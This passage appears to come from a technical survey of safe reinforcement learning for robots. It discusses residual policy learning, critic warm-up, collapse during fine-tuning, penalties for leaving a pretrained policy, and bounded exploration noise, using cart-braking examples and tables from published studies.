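The policy's action is the sum of two parts:

$$\pi_\theta(s) = \pi(s) + f_\theta(s)$$

Here π is the base policy and *f* is the correction, a neural network with weights θ. If the cart's base controller outputs a force of −0.3 and the network outputs 0.05, the cart receives −0.25.

DDPG can learn the correction without any change to the algorithm. Silver and colleagues treat the base policy as part of the environment, which adds π(*s*) to the learner's output. Since π does not depend on θ, the gradient of the sum with respect to θ is the gradient of *f*, and the actor's update does not require a derivative of the base policy. The base policy can therefore be anything that returns an action, such as a list of if-then rules or a planner that searches through possible moves.

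Silver and colleagues want the correction to leave a perfect base policy unchanged, so they initialize the weights of the network's last layer to zero, which makes its output zero in every state. The network can still learn because the gradient for each last-layer weight is the critic's slope times the output of the hidden unit that feeds it, and the hidden outputs are generally not zero. The first update changes only the last layer, and later updates also change the earlier layers.

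In residual policy learning, a zero output makes the cart follow the base controller's commands exactly, unlike the near-zero outputs at the start of plain DDPG.

### Training the critic before the actor

The critic still starts with random weights, and its slope determines how the actor changes. Silver and colleagues therefore begin with a burn-in, during which they train the critic and leave the actor fixed until the critic's loss falls below a threshold β. They used β = 1.0 in every experiment and did not tune it.

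A low loss means the critic's outputs are close to its own targets, but the actor's updates depend on the critic's slope with respect to the action, and the loss does not measure whether that slope is correct. The threshold also depends on the scale of the reward, since multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the squared error by 100. In five of the six tasks, the reward was 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. If the critic and its target network output zero everywhere, every target is 0 or 1, so the loss cannot exceed 1.0 even though the critic has learned nothing. The burn-in may therefore have ended very early in some runs.

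The results of Silver and colleagues are consistent with this possibility, though they do not examine it. Success rates dropped early in training before recovering, and they attribute the drop to the poorly initialised critic. A lower β reduced the drop without much effect on how long training took to converge.

The robot also has to explore during the burn-in. If it executed only the base action, the critic's training data would contain a single action for each state, and the critic could not learn how the reward changes with the action.

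### Six manipulation tasks

In five of the tasks, a simulated Fetch robot moves an object to a target position. In two of these, the robot uses a hook because the object is out of reach. Silver and colleagues combined DDPG with hindsight experience replay, which relabels some stored transitions as if the position the object reached had been the goal, so that failed attempts also provide some reward to learn from. The table gives approximate success rates, averaged over five random seeds.

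| Task | Base controller | Base alone | With learned correction | DDPG with hindsight replay from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | Planner limited to six directions of movement | 0.5 | 1.0 | nearly 1.0 after 2 million steps |
| Slippery push | Rules tuned for about five times more friction | 0.45 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pick and place | Rules that move the gripper too far at each step | 0.5 | 1.0 after 1 million steps | 1.0, with nearly 10 times as many steps |
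| Noisy hook | Rules tuned without sensor noise | 0.15 | 0.8 | no meaningful success |
| Complex hook | Rules tuned for a cube on a clear table | 0.55 | just under 0.8 | no meaningful success |

In the sixth task, a seven-joint arm pushes a cylinder, and the base policy comes from a planner with a learned model of the dynamics. The correction improved on both this base policy and the original planner, and learned faster than DDPG from scratch. However, the base policy required 15,500 steps of experience, most of them to train the model. On a real arm, those steps would also have to be made safe.

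A third baseline used the base policy only for exploration. The learner's own network chose 40% of the actions, the base policy chose 48%, and the remaining 12% were random. This baseline learned the push task only slightly more slowly than the residual method, so much of the residual method's benefit there came from better exploration. In the noisy hook task it needed 5 million steps to have any meaningful success, possibly because the base policy dropped the hook so often. This baseline is not a safe way to start, because an untrained network chooses 40% of the actions.

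### What the zero start secures

Silver and colleagues counted task successes but not constraint violations, so their success rates don't distinguish harmful failures from harmless ones. In the slippery task, the base policy most often failed by pushing the block off the table, but sometimes it moved the block back and forth across the target until time ran out. The final policy reached a success rate of 1.0, so the block stayed on the table in those tests. A million training steps amount to 20,000 attempts at this task, and they do not report how many of those attempts ended with the block on the floor.

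Their experiments therefore support a claim about competence at the end of training. The only safety property that follows from the method itself is that the first policy, without noise, is as safe as the base policy. During training the robot executes

$$a = \pi(s) + f_\theta(s) + \text{noise}$$

and the noise is present from the first step. Silver and colleagues used Gaussian noise with a scale of 0.2 (0.1 in the hook tasks), for actions between −1 and 1, and chose a random action with probability 0.3. If this probability applies at each step, a 50-step episode contains 15 random actions on average, and practically no training episode consists of the base policy alone.

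Even modest noise can make a base controller crash if it has little safety margin. Suppose the cart's controller brakes at full force as soon as the stopping distance *v*²/2 comes within 0.01 of the remaining gap. At speed 0.8, it starts to brake 0.33 from the wall and stops 0.01 short. If we add Gaussian noise of scale 0.2 at every step and clip the total force to the motor's range, noise in the direction of braking has no effect because the motor is already at its limit, but noise in the other direction weakens the braking. The braking force falls to about 0.92 on average, so the cart needs about 0.35 to stop and hits the wall.

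Starting the correction at zero also does not restrict later policies. The correction can grow until it equals −π(*s*), which cancels the base controller and leaves the cart coasting again. A cap on the correction is one way to prevent this.

In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) counted constraint violations. They trained a correction on top of a fixed safe controller in four simulated tasks and compared it with SAC trained from scratch, with five seeds each.

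| Task | Violations, SAC from scratch | Violations, correction on a safe controller | Violations, hard switch to a safe controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole balancing | 74 | 16 | 0 |
| Glucose regulation | 24 | 48 | 0 |
| 3D quadrotor | 2,437 | 1,259 | 50 |
| Four-legged robot | 1,896 | 523 | 0.2 |

The safe controller reduced violations by between half and three quarters in three of the tasks, but did not eliminate them in any. In glucose regulation, average violations doubled, though the results varied so much between seeds that this may be due to chance. The last column gives the results for a learner that hands control to the safe controller near the edge of a safe region. Having a safe controller evidently matters less than having a rule that gives it control when the system is in danger.

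AutoSafe, a method proposed by Cao, Zhao and colleagues, takes a weighted average of the learner's action and the safe action. The weight on the safe action rises to 1 at the edge of the safe region, a rule that plain addition lacks. The rising weight also shrinks the exploration noise near the edge, because the noise is part of the learner's action. AutoSafe had no violations in any of the four tasks, but it needs a model of the dynamics to compute the safe controller and the safe region.

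These measurements contradict a claim still common in the literature. *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (2026) credits residual learning with "safety during exploration" because the baseline controller handles most of the dynamics. The results for the four-legged robot suggest that a baseline controller can make exploration less dangerous, but less dangerous exploration can still be unsafe. *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) lists unconstrained exploration among the weaknesses of existing residual methods.

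### Plugging in connectors on a real robot

Schoettler, Nair and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks*, tested residual learning on hardware. A seven-joint Sawyer arm had to insert three types of electrical connector: USB, D-Sub and a waterproof industrial plug called Model-E. The base policy was a proportional controller, which moves the plug towards a stored socket position *x*\* by an amount proportional to the remaining distance:

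$$\pi(s) = -k\,(x - x^*)$$

The arm started 5 cm above the socket, and the controller brought the plug to the goal in about 10 steps. SAC or TD3 learned the correction. In the hardest version, the learner received only a 32 × 32 greyscale image, and its reward depended on how closely that image matched a picture of the inserted plug.

The table gives success rates over 25 attempts after image-based training. The second number in each cell is the rate when Schoettler and colleagues shifted the stored socket position by up to 1 mm.

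| Connector | Controller alone | With SAC correction | With TD3 correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| USB | 100% / 60% | 100% / 80% | 0% / 0% |
| D-Sub | 100% / 44% | 100% / 64% | 52% / 52% |
| Model-E | 52% / 24% | 100% / 76% | 0% / 0% |

SAC matched or improved on the controller in every case. Training with TD3 ruined the performance of a controller that had inserted the USB plug every time, and made the Model-E result worse than the controller's own 52%. These TD3 results are strong evidence that a good start does not ensure a good final policy.

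Schoettler and colleagues attribute TD3's lack of robustness to its exploration. TD3 uses the same amount of noise throughout training and quickly learns to repeat a path that earned a high reward, whereas SAC adapts its noise. They also noticed that TD3's outputs approached the extremes of the permitted range. This would be especially damaging close to the socket, where the proportional controller's output shrinks towards zero and a large correction easily outweighs it. The outcome changed when the reward was a signal that the USB connection worked. TD3 with the controller then succeeded in every attempt with the exact socket position, but in only 36% with the shifted one, against 60% for the controller alone.

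The base controller did prevent one kind of bad behaviour by keeping the plug centred horizontally. Without it, the learners sometimes lowered the plug in front of or behind the socket, which made the image look more like the goal without inserting the plug. Schoettler and colleagues present residual learning partly as a way to reduce unsafe exploration, but they do not report jams, excessive forces or damaged connectors, so the study measures success on real hardware rather than safety during training.

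### Where a safe start stops being safe

A base policy is safe only under certain conditions, and these depend on where it came from.

A hand-designed controller is usually the easiest to check because engineers can analyse it mathematically, but the analysis relies on their assumptions about the machine. For example, the cart's braking rule assumes a mass of 1. If a load raises the mass to 2, the stopping distance from speed 0.8 doubles from 0.32 to 0.64, and the cart starts braking much too late. Similarly, in the connector experiments on real hardware, an error of at most 1 mm in the socket position cut the D-Sub controller's success rate from 100% to 44%.

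A policy trained in simulation can make its early mistakes without damaging anything, but its safety on the real machine depends on how well the simulator matches it. Silver and colleagues' experiments illustrate how much a mismatch can reduce performance. They tuned controllers in one version of a simulated world and ran them in another. Lowering the block's friction coefficient from 1.0 to 0.18 reduced a pushing controller's success rate from nearly perfect to 0.45, and sensor noise reduced a hook controller's success rate from nearly perfect to 0.15. They wrote these controllers by hand, but a trained policy can also rely on the details of its simulator.

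*Residual Compliant Policy* (2026) reduces the mismatch by including the robot's real safeguards in the simulation. The simulated robot has the same safety stops as the real one and the same low-level controller, which adjusts the motion in response to contact forces. An episode ends as a failure if the contact force exceeds the stop's limit, and the reward penalizes forces above a lower limit to discourage the learner from approaching the stop. The base policy is frozen, and the correction's output layer starts at zero. The paper states that exploration therefore stays within the region where the base policy succeeds, but the zero start supports this only for the beginning of training. After that, the safety stops are the more dependable protection because they work regardless of what the correction has learned.

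A policy cloned from demonstrations is a neural network trained to reproduce recorded actions. *Residual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Alakuijala et al., 2021) points out that the recordings may not include recoveries from failure or states near the edge of the workspace. If a careful operator keeps the cart in the middle half of the track, the recordings contain no example of braking near a wall, and the network's output there is unreliable. Small errors also compound, because each one can move the machine further from the recorded states, which is likely to make the next error larger.

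Alakuijala and colleagues trained corrections to cloned policies in seven simulated manipulation tasks. They chose clones with success rates from about 30% to 90%, several of them below 50%. Success rates fell only slightly, if at all, when residual training began, whereas fine-tuning the whole cloned network with an untrained critic reduced them to almost zero. They concluded that residual training is viable on real systems where performance should not drop sharply, but the pandemic prevented them from testing this on a physical robot. The size of the initial exploration was an important setting, and they chose it by trying values from 0.01 to 1, which is harmless in a simulator but could damage a real arm.

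Later methods try to fill gaps in the demonstrations. *Res-HIL* (2026) has a person intervene in states where the cloned policy fails and learns the correction from these interventions. *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* restricts exploration in states where the base policy is confident and allows more where it is uncertain. This is meant to reduce the number of trials needed, but it has a safety drawback because it allows more exploration in states outside the demonstrations, where the base policy is least able to recover from a bad action.

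### A backup controller as the first policy

In *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, Cao, Borrelli and Joa (2025) propose starting learning from a cautious backup controller, the kind that normally takes over only in an emergency. Their approach follows low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adapts large language models by freezing the original weights and training small added modules that contribute nothing at first. They freeze the backup controller and add a neural network whose final linear layers start at zero, so the combined policy initially behaves exactly like the backup. The backup acts alone very close to the target.

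This is the same zero start as in *Residual Policy Learning*, but Cao, Borrelli and Joa add two requirements. The backup must come with a certified region, a set of states that the system never leaves under the backup's control and from which it settles at the target. Every update to the network must also preserve safety. At each iteration, the algorithm

1. computes an ordinary gradient update and runs the resulting policy to measure its safety;
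2. uses this result and those of recent trial updates to estimate which changes to the weights are safe;
3. selects the estimated safe change closest to the ordinary update;
4. tests the new policy and repeats the calculation more cautiously if it breaks a constraint.

If the first policy is safe and each accepted update keeps it safe, every policy in the sequence is safe. In practice, the tests cover only a chosen set of critical scenarios, so the result depends on how well that set is chosen. The first step also runs a policy that may be unsafe, so a designer would want to run these trials in a simulator. The protection would then again depend on the simulator's accuracy.

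Cao, Borrelli and Joa report two small tests. In the first, a network had to fit a wavy curve without exceeding a limit of 1.4, although parts of the curve were above that limit. The network started at zero, followed the curve where the limit allowed, flattened out elsewhere and never exceeded the limit. A version that used a penalty instead of the safety calculation did exceed it.

The second test used the same physics as the cart, with position and speed limited to ±15 and force to ±1. The backup was a standard feedback controller. The network learned to imitate a deliberately harmful "expert", an aggressive controller with random disturbances, which failed to reach the target safely from a substantial part of the state space. After 16 rounds of training, the learned policy's behaviour had moved towards the expert's, but it could still reach the target from the region where the backup could.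 Neither test used a reward or a critic, so they do not show how well the method would work when a poorly trained critic gives the actor misleading updates.

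## How an untrained critic can undo a safe starting policy

In residual learning, the base policy keeps running alongside the learner. In fine-tuning, the designer copies a pretrained network into the actor, and updates can change all of its weights. The critic often starts with random weights because cloning a policy from demonstrations doesn't produce a critic. Offline reinforcement learning does produce one, but it is trained only on recorded data.

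In *Watch and Match*, Haldar, Mathur and colleagues (2022) attribute the danger to the actor update's dependence on the critic's slope, which is close to arbitrary before the critic is trained. They report that performance drops immediately and the actor forgets its good behaviour. Alakuijala and colleagues saw the same result when they fine-tuned cloned policies with an untrained critic.

### Six updates from a safe action to a collision

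Suppose the cart is 0.4 from the wall and moving towards it at speed 0.8. Braking with a constant force *F* stops it in a distance of 0.32/*F*, so it needs a force of at least 0.8 to avoid hitting the wall. The pretrained actor outputs −0.9, which stops the cart about 0.04 short of the wall.

The critic learned from recordings of a careful controller, which in this state contain only the forces −0.95 and −0.85. Assume both forces actually lead to a return of −4, but the critic's targets are −4.1 for −0.95 and −3.9 for −0.85. A straight line through these two points has a slope of 0.2/0.1 = 2. Extended to full force towards the wall, the line predicts a return of −0.2, the highest for any force the motor can produce. The recordings contain no transition that contradicts this prediction.

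To keep the arithmetic simple, let the actor's output in this state be a single weight, with a learning rate of 0.01. Each update then raises the force by 0.01 × 2 = 0.02:

| Updates | Force | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.90 | 0.36 | stops before the wall |
| 5 | −0.80 | 0.40 | stops at the wall |
| 6 | −0.78 | 0.41 | hits the wall at speed 0.13 |

DDPG makes one update per time step. If the cart acts every 0.05 time units, the actor becomes unsafe in 0.3 time units. The number of updates would differ in a real network, which has thousands of weights, but small errors in the critic's targets can be enough to make the actor unsafe. Here the targets were off by only 2.5%, and the slope was wrong because the recorded forces were so close together. If the recordings had contained the forces −1 and 1, the same target errors would have given a slope of 0.1, and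 the actor would have needed 100 updates to reach the limit instead of 5.

The error can also spread to earlier states. Their target *y* includes the critic's estimate for the actor's next action, so once the actor moves to an overrated action, the overestimate enters the targets for the states that lead there. The learner can discover the mistake only by executing the action. Even then, the correction may be slow if the replay buffer already holds many recorded transitions. If it holds a million, then after 1,000 steps in the environment, a new transition appears on average in only about one of every four batches of 256.

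### Collapse after offline training

The studies that show such collapses measured return or success rate. None of the fine-tuning studies discussed below counted constraint violations, so a drop in performance is only indirect evidence of danger. For example, a walking robot can lose reward by falling over or merely by slowing down.

In *Finetuning from Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Kay and colleagues (2023) studied four simulated robots that run or walk. They pretrained each actor and critic for 500,000 updates with TD3-BC, a version of TD3 that penalises the actor for departing from the recorded actions. They then trained for 200,000 steps in the environment, either with TD3-BC again or with plain TD3, which has no such penalty. They kept everything else the same and repeated each run with ten seeds.

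With plain TD3, returns on some datasets fell suddenly when online training began. Luo and colleagues attribute this to a critic that is inaccurate at first and too optimistic about unfamiliar states. The collapse was more noticeable and recovery was harder when the recordings came from a single half-trained policy than when they came from that policy's whole replay buffer, which is more diverse. This agrees with the cart example, where a narrow range of recorded forces made the slope unreliable. TD3-BC trained stably but improved slowly.

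The table gives the normalised scores before and after online training, where 100 is roughly expert level. ± is the spread across seeds, shown where it was large.

| Robot | TD3, diverse data | TD3, narrow data | TD3-BC, narrow data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 78 → 128 | 113 → 123 | 111 → 121 |
| HalfCheetah | 44 → 70 | 47 → 70 | 47 → 49 |
| Hopper | 46 → 103 | 55 → 89 (± 28) | 55 → 58 |
| Walker2d | 73 → 100 | 81 → 82 (± 21) | 81 → 85 |

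A reader who saw only these scores would probably choose TD3, because the collapse happened between the two measurements. For Walker2d with narrow data, the average was barely above its starting level after 200,000 steps, and the wide spread suggests that some seeds were still well below that level.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether the replay buffer caused the collapse. They tried starting it empty, filling it with the recordings, and fixing the proportion of old and new data in each batch. With narrow data, the collapse occurred whether or not they reused the recordings. They concluded that changing how the data is sampled is unlikely to prevent the collapse unless the algorithm also deals with the critic's errors. This is an argument by elimination, but it is fairly strong because the pretrained networks were the same and only the penalty on the actor differed. They state that they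 did not consider safety and that collecting data with such algorithms may be unsafe.

### A critic that underrates good actions

A critic can also mislead the actor by being too pessimistic. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, examined fine-tuning that discards the recorded data after pretraining. In a simulated kitchen task, two common offline methods, conservative Q-learning (CQL) and implicit Q-learning (IQL), fell to nearly 0% success at the start of fine-tuning and never recovered. Cal-QL, a variant of CQL designed for fine-tuning, also dropped at first but recovered, though it had difficulty improving on its pretrained performance.

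Zhou and colleagues describe a "downward spiral" in the critic's estimates. Conservative pretraining gives low values to actions absent from the recordings. When the pretrained actor runs in the environment, it reaches states and actions slightly outside those recordings. The targets for these new transitions use the critic's low values, so the critic lowers its estimates for the actor's actions. CQL and Cal-QL also keep lowering the values of unseen actions during further training. By the time the critic recovers, the actor may have lost its skill.

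This kind of error does harm when it changes how the critic ranks actions. If the critic underestimated the return by 10 for every force on the cart, the slope of its estimates would still be correct and the actor would still brake. If it underestimated the return only for a force of −0.9, the actor would move away from a safe action, just as it does when the critic overrates an unsafe one.

Zhou and colleagues distinguish *unlearning*, a drop in performance from which the agent may recover, from *forgetting*, which destroys the pretrained skill almost beyond recovery. They accept that some unlearning may be unavoidable, because in some tasks a small change in the action has a huge effect on the return. The distinction matters for the final policy but much less for safety during training, because an agent that recovers has still executed bad policies before recovering.

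### Which critic to start from

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only*, paired a HalfCheetah actor that scored 48 with several critics. One came from the actor's own offline training with Cal-QL. Three others came from a SAC agent trained online from scratch, saved at the points when its policy scored 12, 42 and 52.

All three online-trained critics led to faster improvement and higher final scores than the offline critic. With the critic from the weakest SAC agent, performance dropped at first because the critic did not match the actor, but it then recovered rapidly and overtook performance with the offline critic. A designer would therefore prefer this critic to the offline one if only the final score mattered, but not if a bad early phase had to be avoided. When Xiao and colleagues tested a random critic, the actor's performance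 deteriorated.

A critic trained online is useful for diagnosis in a simulator. On a real machine, however, a designer could get one only by letting a random agent learn from scratch, which is the danger a pretrained actor is meant to avoid.

Zhou and colleagues used their method, Warm-Start RL (WSRL), to test separately how much pretraining the actor and pretraining the critic help. Starting from the pretrained actor made learning much faster in the kitchen tasks. Starting from the pretrained critic sped up learning for a four-legged robot navigating a maze, but gave no additional benefit in some other domains. They suggest that the maze recordings covered more of the environment and therefore produced a better critic.

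### The 2026 dispute over pretraining the critic

*Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (Dong, Polonsky and colleagues, July 2026) compared pretrained and random critics on six simulated manipulation tasks, with three seeds each and the same pretrained actor. Pretraining the critic improved success rates little or not at all, and it made learning worse in several tasks.

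Their explanation is that a critic's estimates depend on which policy chooses the later actions. A critic trained on the base policy's data estimates values as if the base policy will keep choosing actions. Fine-tuning eventually needs the values for a better policy, and these can rank actions differently. Dong and colleagues tested this with base policies that succeeded almost every time, and the two kinds of critic still ranked actions differently, although their rankings were close. Three attempts to improve the critic's target during offline training did not remove the difference.

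This argument applies mainly to later training. For the first small update, the actor needs exactly the base policy's values, because they predict what happens if the actor deviates briefly and the base policy then takes over. In the cart example, an accurate critic of these values would show that weaker braking now cannot be corrected later.

Dong and colleagues found a second problem that does affect the first update. A single policy produces a narrow range of actions, and a critic trained on its data gave almost the same value to every action in a state. Such a critic may predict the average return well, but it can't be used to work out how the actor should change its actions. They proposed collecting data with several policies trained on the same demonstrations, which improved performance by 26% on average over ordinary pretraining. On a real machine, each additional policy would need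 to be safe too.

In *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (August 2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues went further. They train only the actor offline, by cloning, and then give it a fresh critic with a short warm-up on the recordings, usually 10,000 updates. They argue that long training on mostly poor recordings makes a critic's estimates too pessimistic, whereas a fresh critic starts inaccurate but learns quickly. In a small artificial problem they built with 16 states, a fresh critic became accurate faster than one carried over from offline training. However, they designed the recordings to lead to a bad end state, so this shows only that a carried-over critic can be misleading. They also kept the actor fixed while comparing the critics, so the example doesn't show whether a fresh critic would damage the actor.

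On the robot tasks, the fresh critic usually did at least as well as the inherited one by the end of training. The table compares the two for one of the four algorithms Li and colleagues tested. Each cell gives the success rate at the start and end of online training, averaged over the five tasks in that domain.

| Domain | Critic trained offline | Fresh critic |
|---|---|---|
| Moving three cubes | 5% → 58% | 1% → 80% |
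| Scene with drawers and windows | 84% → 100% | 8% → 100% |

In the scene tasks, both versions finished with perfect success, but the version with the fresh critic started at 8% and the other at 84%. Most of this gap probably arose because the cloned actor had no critic to guide it towards the goal during offline training, rather than because of the fresh critic. Still, the comparison shows that versions with the same final success rate can perform very differently earlier in training. In three tasks from another benchmark, Robomimic, the fresh critic gave no consistent advantage.

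These results are compatible with the earlier reports of collapse because Luo and colleagues examined the drop in performance when fine-tuning begins, while the 2026 studies mainly compare the long-run performance that different critics lead to. A learner can fail badly early on and still finish with an excellent policy. Early failures are acceptable if they only use simulator time, but not if a real cart hits the wall each time.

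The 2026 algorithms also limit the harm a bad critic can do. The main algorithm in Dong and colleagues' experiments allows only small, capped changes to the base policy's actions and can still choose the original ones. They also found no benefit from pretraining the critic with RLPD, an algorithm without this cap, so the cap cannot fully explain their result. In three of the four algorithms Li and colleagues tested, the actor's loss includes a term that pulls it towards the cloned behaviour. These papers therefore do not show that it is safe to attach a randomly initialised critic to an actor without such protections.

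### What a warm-up changes

A warm-up prepares the critic before the actor starts to learn freely. The burn-in in *Residual Policy Learning* was an early version. The later studies use the word for procedures with quite different risks:

| Study | Source of data | Actor during warm-up | Critic during warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 5,000 new steps by the pretrained actor | frozen | frozen |
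| Xiao and colleagues | new steps by the pretrained actor, with some random actions | frozen | trained |
| Li and colleagues | existing recordings | trained | trained |

During WSRL's warm-up, the pretrained actor fills the replay buffer with its own experience, and neither network learns until the warm-up ends. This phase is therefore as safe as the pretrained actor. Zhou and colleagues found that results were worse or much more variable without the warm-up in three environments. Using the same number of transitions from the old recordings instead did not work as well, which suggests that the critic needs data from the states the actor now visits. Even with the warm-up, performance dropped at first but recovered quickly.

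Zhou and colleagues also tested WSRL on a real robot arm that had to insert a block with pegs into a frame. After 11 minutes of collecting warm-up data and 7 minutes of training, the arm succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts, up from 13 of 20 before fine-tuning. A competing method without a pretrained actor succeeded in none of its 20 attempts after 50 minutes. These results strongly support starting from a pretrained actor, but they cover only whether the arm inserted the block, not how often it struck the frame during training.

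Xiao and colleagues train the critic while the actor stays frozen, and replace a small proportion of the actor's actions, for example 10%, with random ones. Without this phase, the agent failed completely on difficult tasks. The random actions helped most when the pretrained actor's behaviour was narrow.

A careful controller's behaviour is likely to be narrow, but a single random action can make it crash. Suppose the cart is again 0.4 from the wall, moving towards it at 0.8, and receives full force towards the wall for one step of 0.05 time units. Its speed rises to 0.85, and the gap shrinks to 0.359. Even with full braking, the cart now needs a distance of 0.361 to stop, so it hits the wall. If 10% of actions were random, a warm-up of 5,000 steps would contain about 500 random actions.

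Li and colleagues avoid this risk by using existing recordings for the warm-up, so the machine doesn't move. However, they let the new critic change the actor during the warm-up because this generally improved later performance. The first policy to run in the environment is therefore not the pretrained one, and a designer who had tested the pretrained policy for safety would need to test the changed policy separately.

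A longer or more intensive warm-up cannot remove the problem entirely. Data from the frozen actor make the critic more accurate near that actor's behaviour, but the critic has to extrapolate again once the actor moves away. Xiao and colleagues reduced the early drop by increasing critic updates per environment step from 4 to 16, but some of it remained. They evaluated the agent only every 10,000 or 20,000 steps in these tests, so they could have missed shorter drops. The critics in all of these studies predict reward, so even a perfect critic would not account for collisions that the reward leaves out.

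### Penalties for leaving the pretrained policy

A designer can also restrain the actor directly, by penalising it for leaving the pretrained policy. For the cart, suppose the actor maximises the critic's estimate minus a penalty *k*(*a* − *a*₀)², where *a*₀ is the pretrained action. If the critic's slope is a constant *g*, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$g - 2k(a-a_0) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a-a_0 = \frac{g}{2k}$$

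With the wrong slope of 2 and *k* = 10, the force moves by 0.1, from −0.9 to the limit of −0.8. With a slope of 20, it moves by 1, and the cart accelerates towards the wall. The penalty reduces the effect of the critic's error in proportion to *k*, but it does not cap that effect, and nobody knows in advance how wrong the slope will be.

Xiao and colleagues tested a penalty that keeps the actor close to the actions in its replay buffer. The penalty eliminated the early drop in performance but could limit final performance. When they applied it to only the latest 20,000 transitions, the agent improved faster at first but later collapsed. A likely reason is that recent transitions come from the changing actor, so the penalty no longer keeps it near the pretrained policy.

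Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Freeze, Don't Clone* (October 2026). Their agents have a separate network that imitates the recorded behaviour and can represent several good actions in the same state. After discarding the recordings, they either kept training this network on the agent's new data or froze it. They tested three algorithms on 35 tasks with three seeds each, and measured success rates.

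Freezing the network was consistently better. In a task with two cubes, the final success rate was 0.85 when Islam and colleagues froze the network at the start of online training and 0.40 when they never froze it. In a robot soccer task, the rates were 0.71 and 0.19. Varying the weight of the cloning loss from a tenth of its default to ten times the default did not prevent the collapse. One of the algorithms trains a separate actor and pulls it towards the frozen network, and success fell to zero when they removed that pull. Collecting 25,000 transitions with the pretrained agent beforehand prevented total failure when cloning continued, but freezing still gave better results.

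Cloning new data doesn't always lead to collapse, however. Luo and colleagues' TD3-BC agents remained stable on the walking tasks even when they trained only on new data. Those tasks reward progress at every step, so the critic may recover more easily than in manipulation tasks where most attempts earn little or no reward.

Luo and colleagues proposed a compromise called TD3-C, which requires the average squared difference between the actor's actions and those of its target network to stay below 0.00001. Training was more stable than with TD3 and usually faster than with TD3-BC, but TD3-C still collapsed on the narrow Ant data when the buffer started with the recordings.

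This limit controls how quickly the policy changes, but not how far it eventually moves, because the target network follows the actor. It also applies only to the average change across states. If one state in 1,000 is close to a wall and the actions in all other states stay the same, the force near the wall can change by 0.1 at once, which is the cart's entire margin in the example.

Haldar and colleagues adjust the strength of the cloning penalty automatically. They set its weight to the proportion of states in a batch where the critic assigns a higher value to the pretrained policy's action than to the current actor's. On 14 real manipulation tasks, with one demonstration and an hour of training each, the average success rate was 90.1%, compared with 36.1% for the cloned policy alone.

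The rule's weakness as a safeguard is that it relies on the critic whose errors it is supposed to guard against. In the cart example, the critic wrongly gives a higher value to a force of −0.78 than to the pretrained −0.9. If it makes the same mistake in most states, the penalty's weight falls towards zero when the penalty is most needed.

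## Limiting exploration noise: what it prevents and what it does to the gradient

Even a frozen actor can cause an accident, because the machine executes the actor's output plus noise. In the example of the six updates, the pretrained actor brakes with a force of 0.9 and the cart needs at least 0.8, so noise that steadily pushes the cart towards the wall with a force of more than 0.1 is enough to cause a collision. A noise limit addresses this danger, but it doesn't prevent bad updates to the actor and can cause some of them.

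### Small, clipped and time-correlated noise

Small Gaussian noise makes unsafe actions rare but does not rule them out. Suppose an action is unsafe when the noise exceeds three standard deviations in one direction, which happens with probability 0.00135 at each step. If the draws are independent, about 74% of 1,000-step runs include at least one unsafe action (1 − 0.99865¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). The expected number over a long DDPG run of 2.5 million steps is about 3,400. Even with a threshold of five standard deviations, it is about 0.7.

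Noise with a hard bound smaller than the margin never exceeds the margin. Clipping imposes the bound by replacing any value beyond it with the bound, and redrawing does so by sampling again until a value falls inside. Clipping keeps more of the exploration. If the bound is one standard deviation of the original noise, the clipped noise has 72% of the original standard deviation and the redrawn noise has 54%.

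Noise described as "clipped" isn't necessarily limited enough to be useful. Hollenstein and colleagues clip their noise to the range from −1 to 1 before they scale it to the machine's action range. For the cart, this would still allow a push of full force. Their formula also contains a scaling factor, normally 1, and setting it to 0.1 would cap the noise at a tenth of the cart's full force. They instead used the factor to reduce the noise gradually over training, which generally improved the learned policies and made results more consistent between seeds. This kind of schedule is awkward for a learner with a safe starting policy, though, because the noise is largest at the beginning, when the critic is least reliable.

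At any one step, time-correlated noise is as likely to cross the margin as independent noise of equal spread, but its crossings come in clusters and push the machine further. Researchers describe the correlation by the noise's "colour". White noise is independent from step to step, Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise changes slowly, and pink noise lies in between. *A Temporally Correlated Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that earlier studies got the best results from pink noise in off-policy algorithms, and from a colour between white and pink in on-policy ones. *Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL* (2026) concludes that the best colour depends on what the agent has to explore. None of these recommendations takes safety into account.

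*Technical Report on Reinforcement Learning Control on the Lucas-Nülle Inverted Pendulum* (2024) notes that correlated noise is better at setting a heavy machine in motion, which makes it both helpful and dangerous. A check on single actions can miss the difference between correlated and independent noise. *Colored Noise in PPO* (2023), for example, keeps the policy's usual Gaussian distribution at each step and only correlates the draws over time.

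Published settings for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise can also mislead, because how long the noise persists depends on the time step as well as θ. With the original DDPG value of θ = 0.15 and a time step of one, each noise value retains 85% of the previous one, and a push to the action fades over six or seven steps. Hollenstein and colleagues took the same θ from a widely used library, together with a time step of 0.01, so each value retains 99.85% of the previous one and a push lasts for hundreds of steps.

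Action noise doesn't depend on the state, as *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* (2017) points out, so all these kinds of noise are as large beside a wall as in the middle of the track. A designer can instead restrict the noise to a safe set, the range of actions that are safe in the current state. This gives the strongest protection of the four, if someone can compute the set.

### How far bounded noise can move the machine

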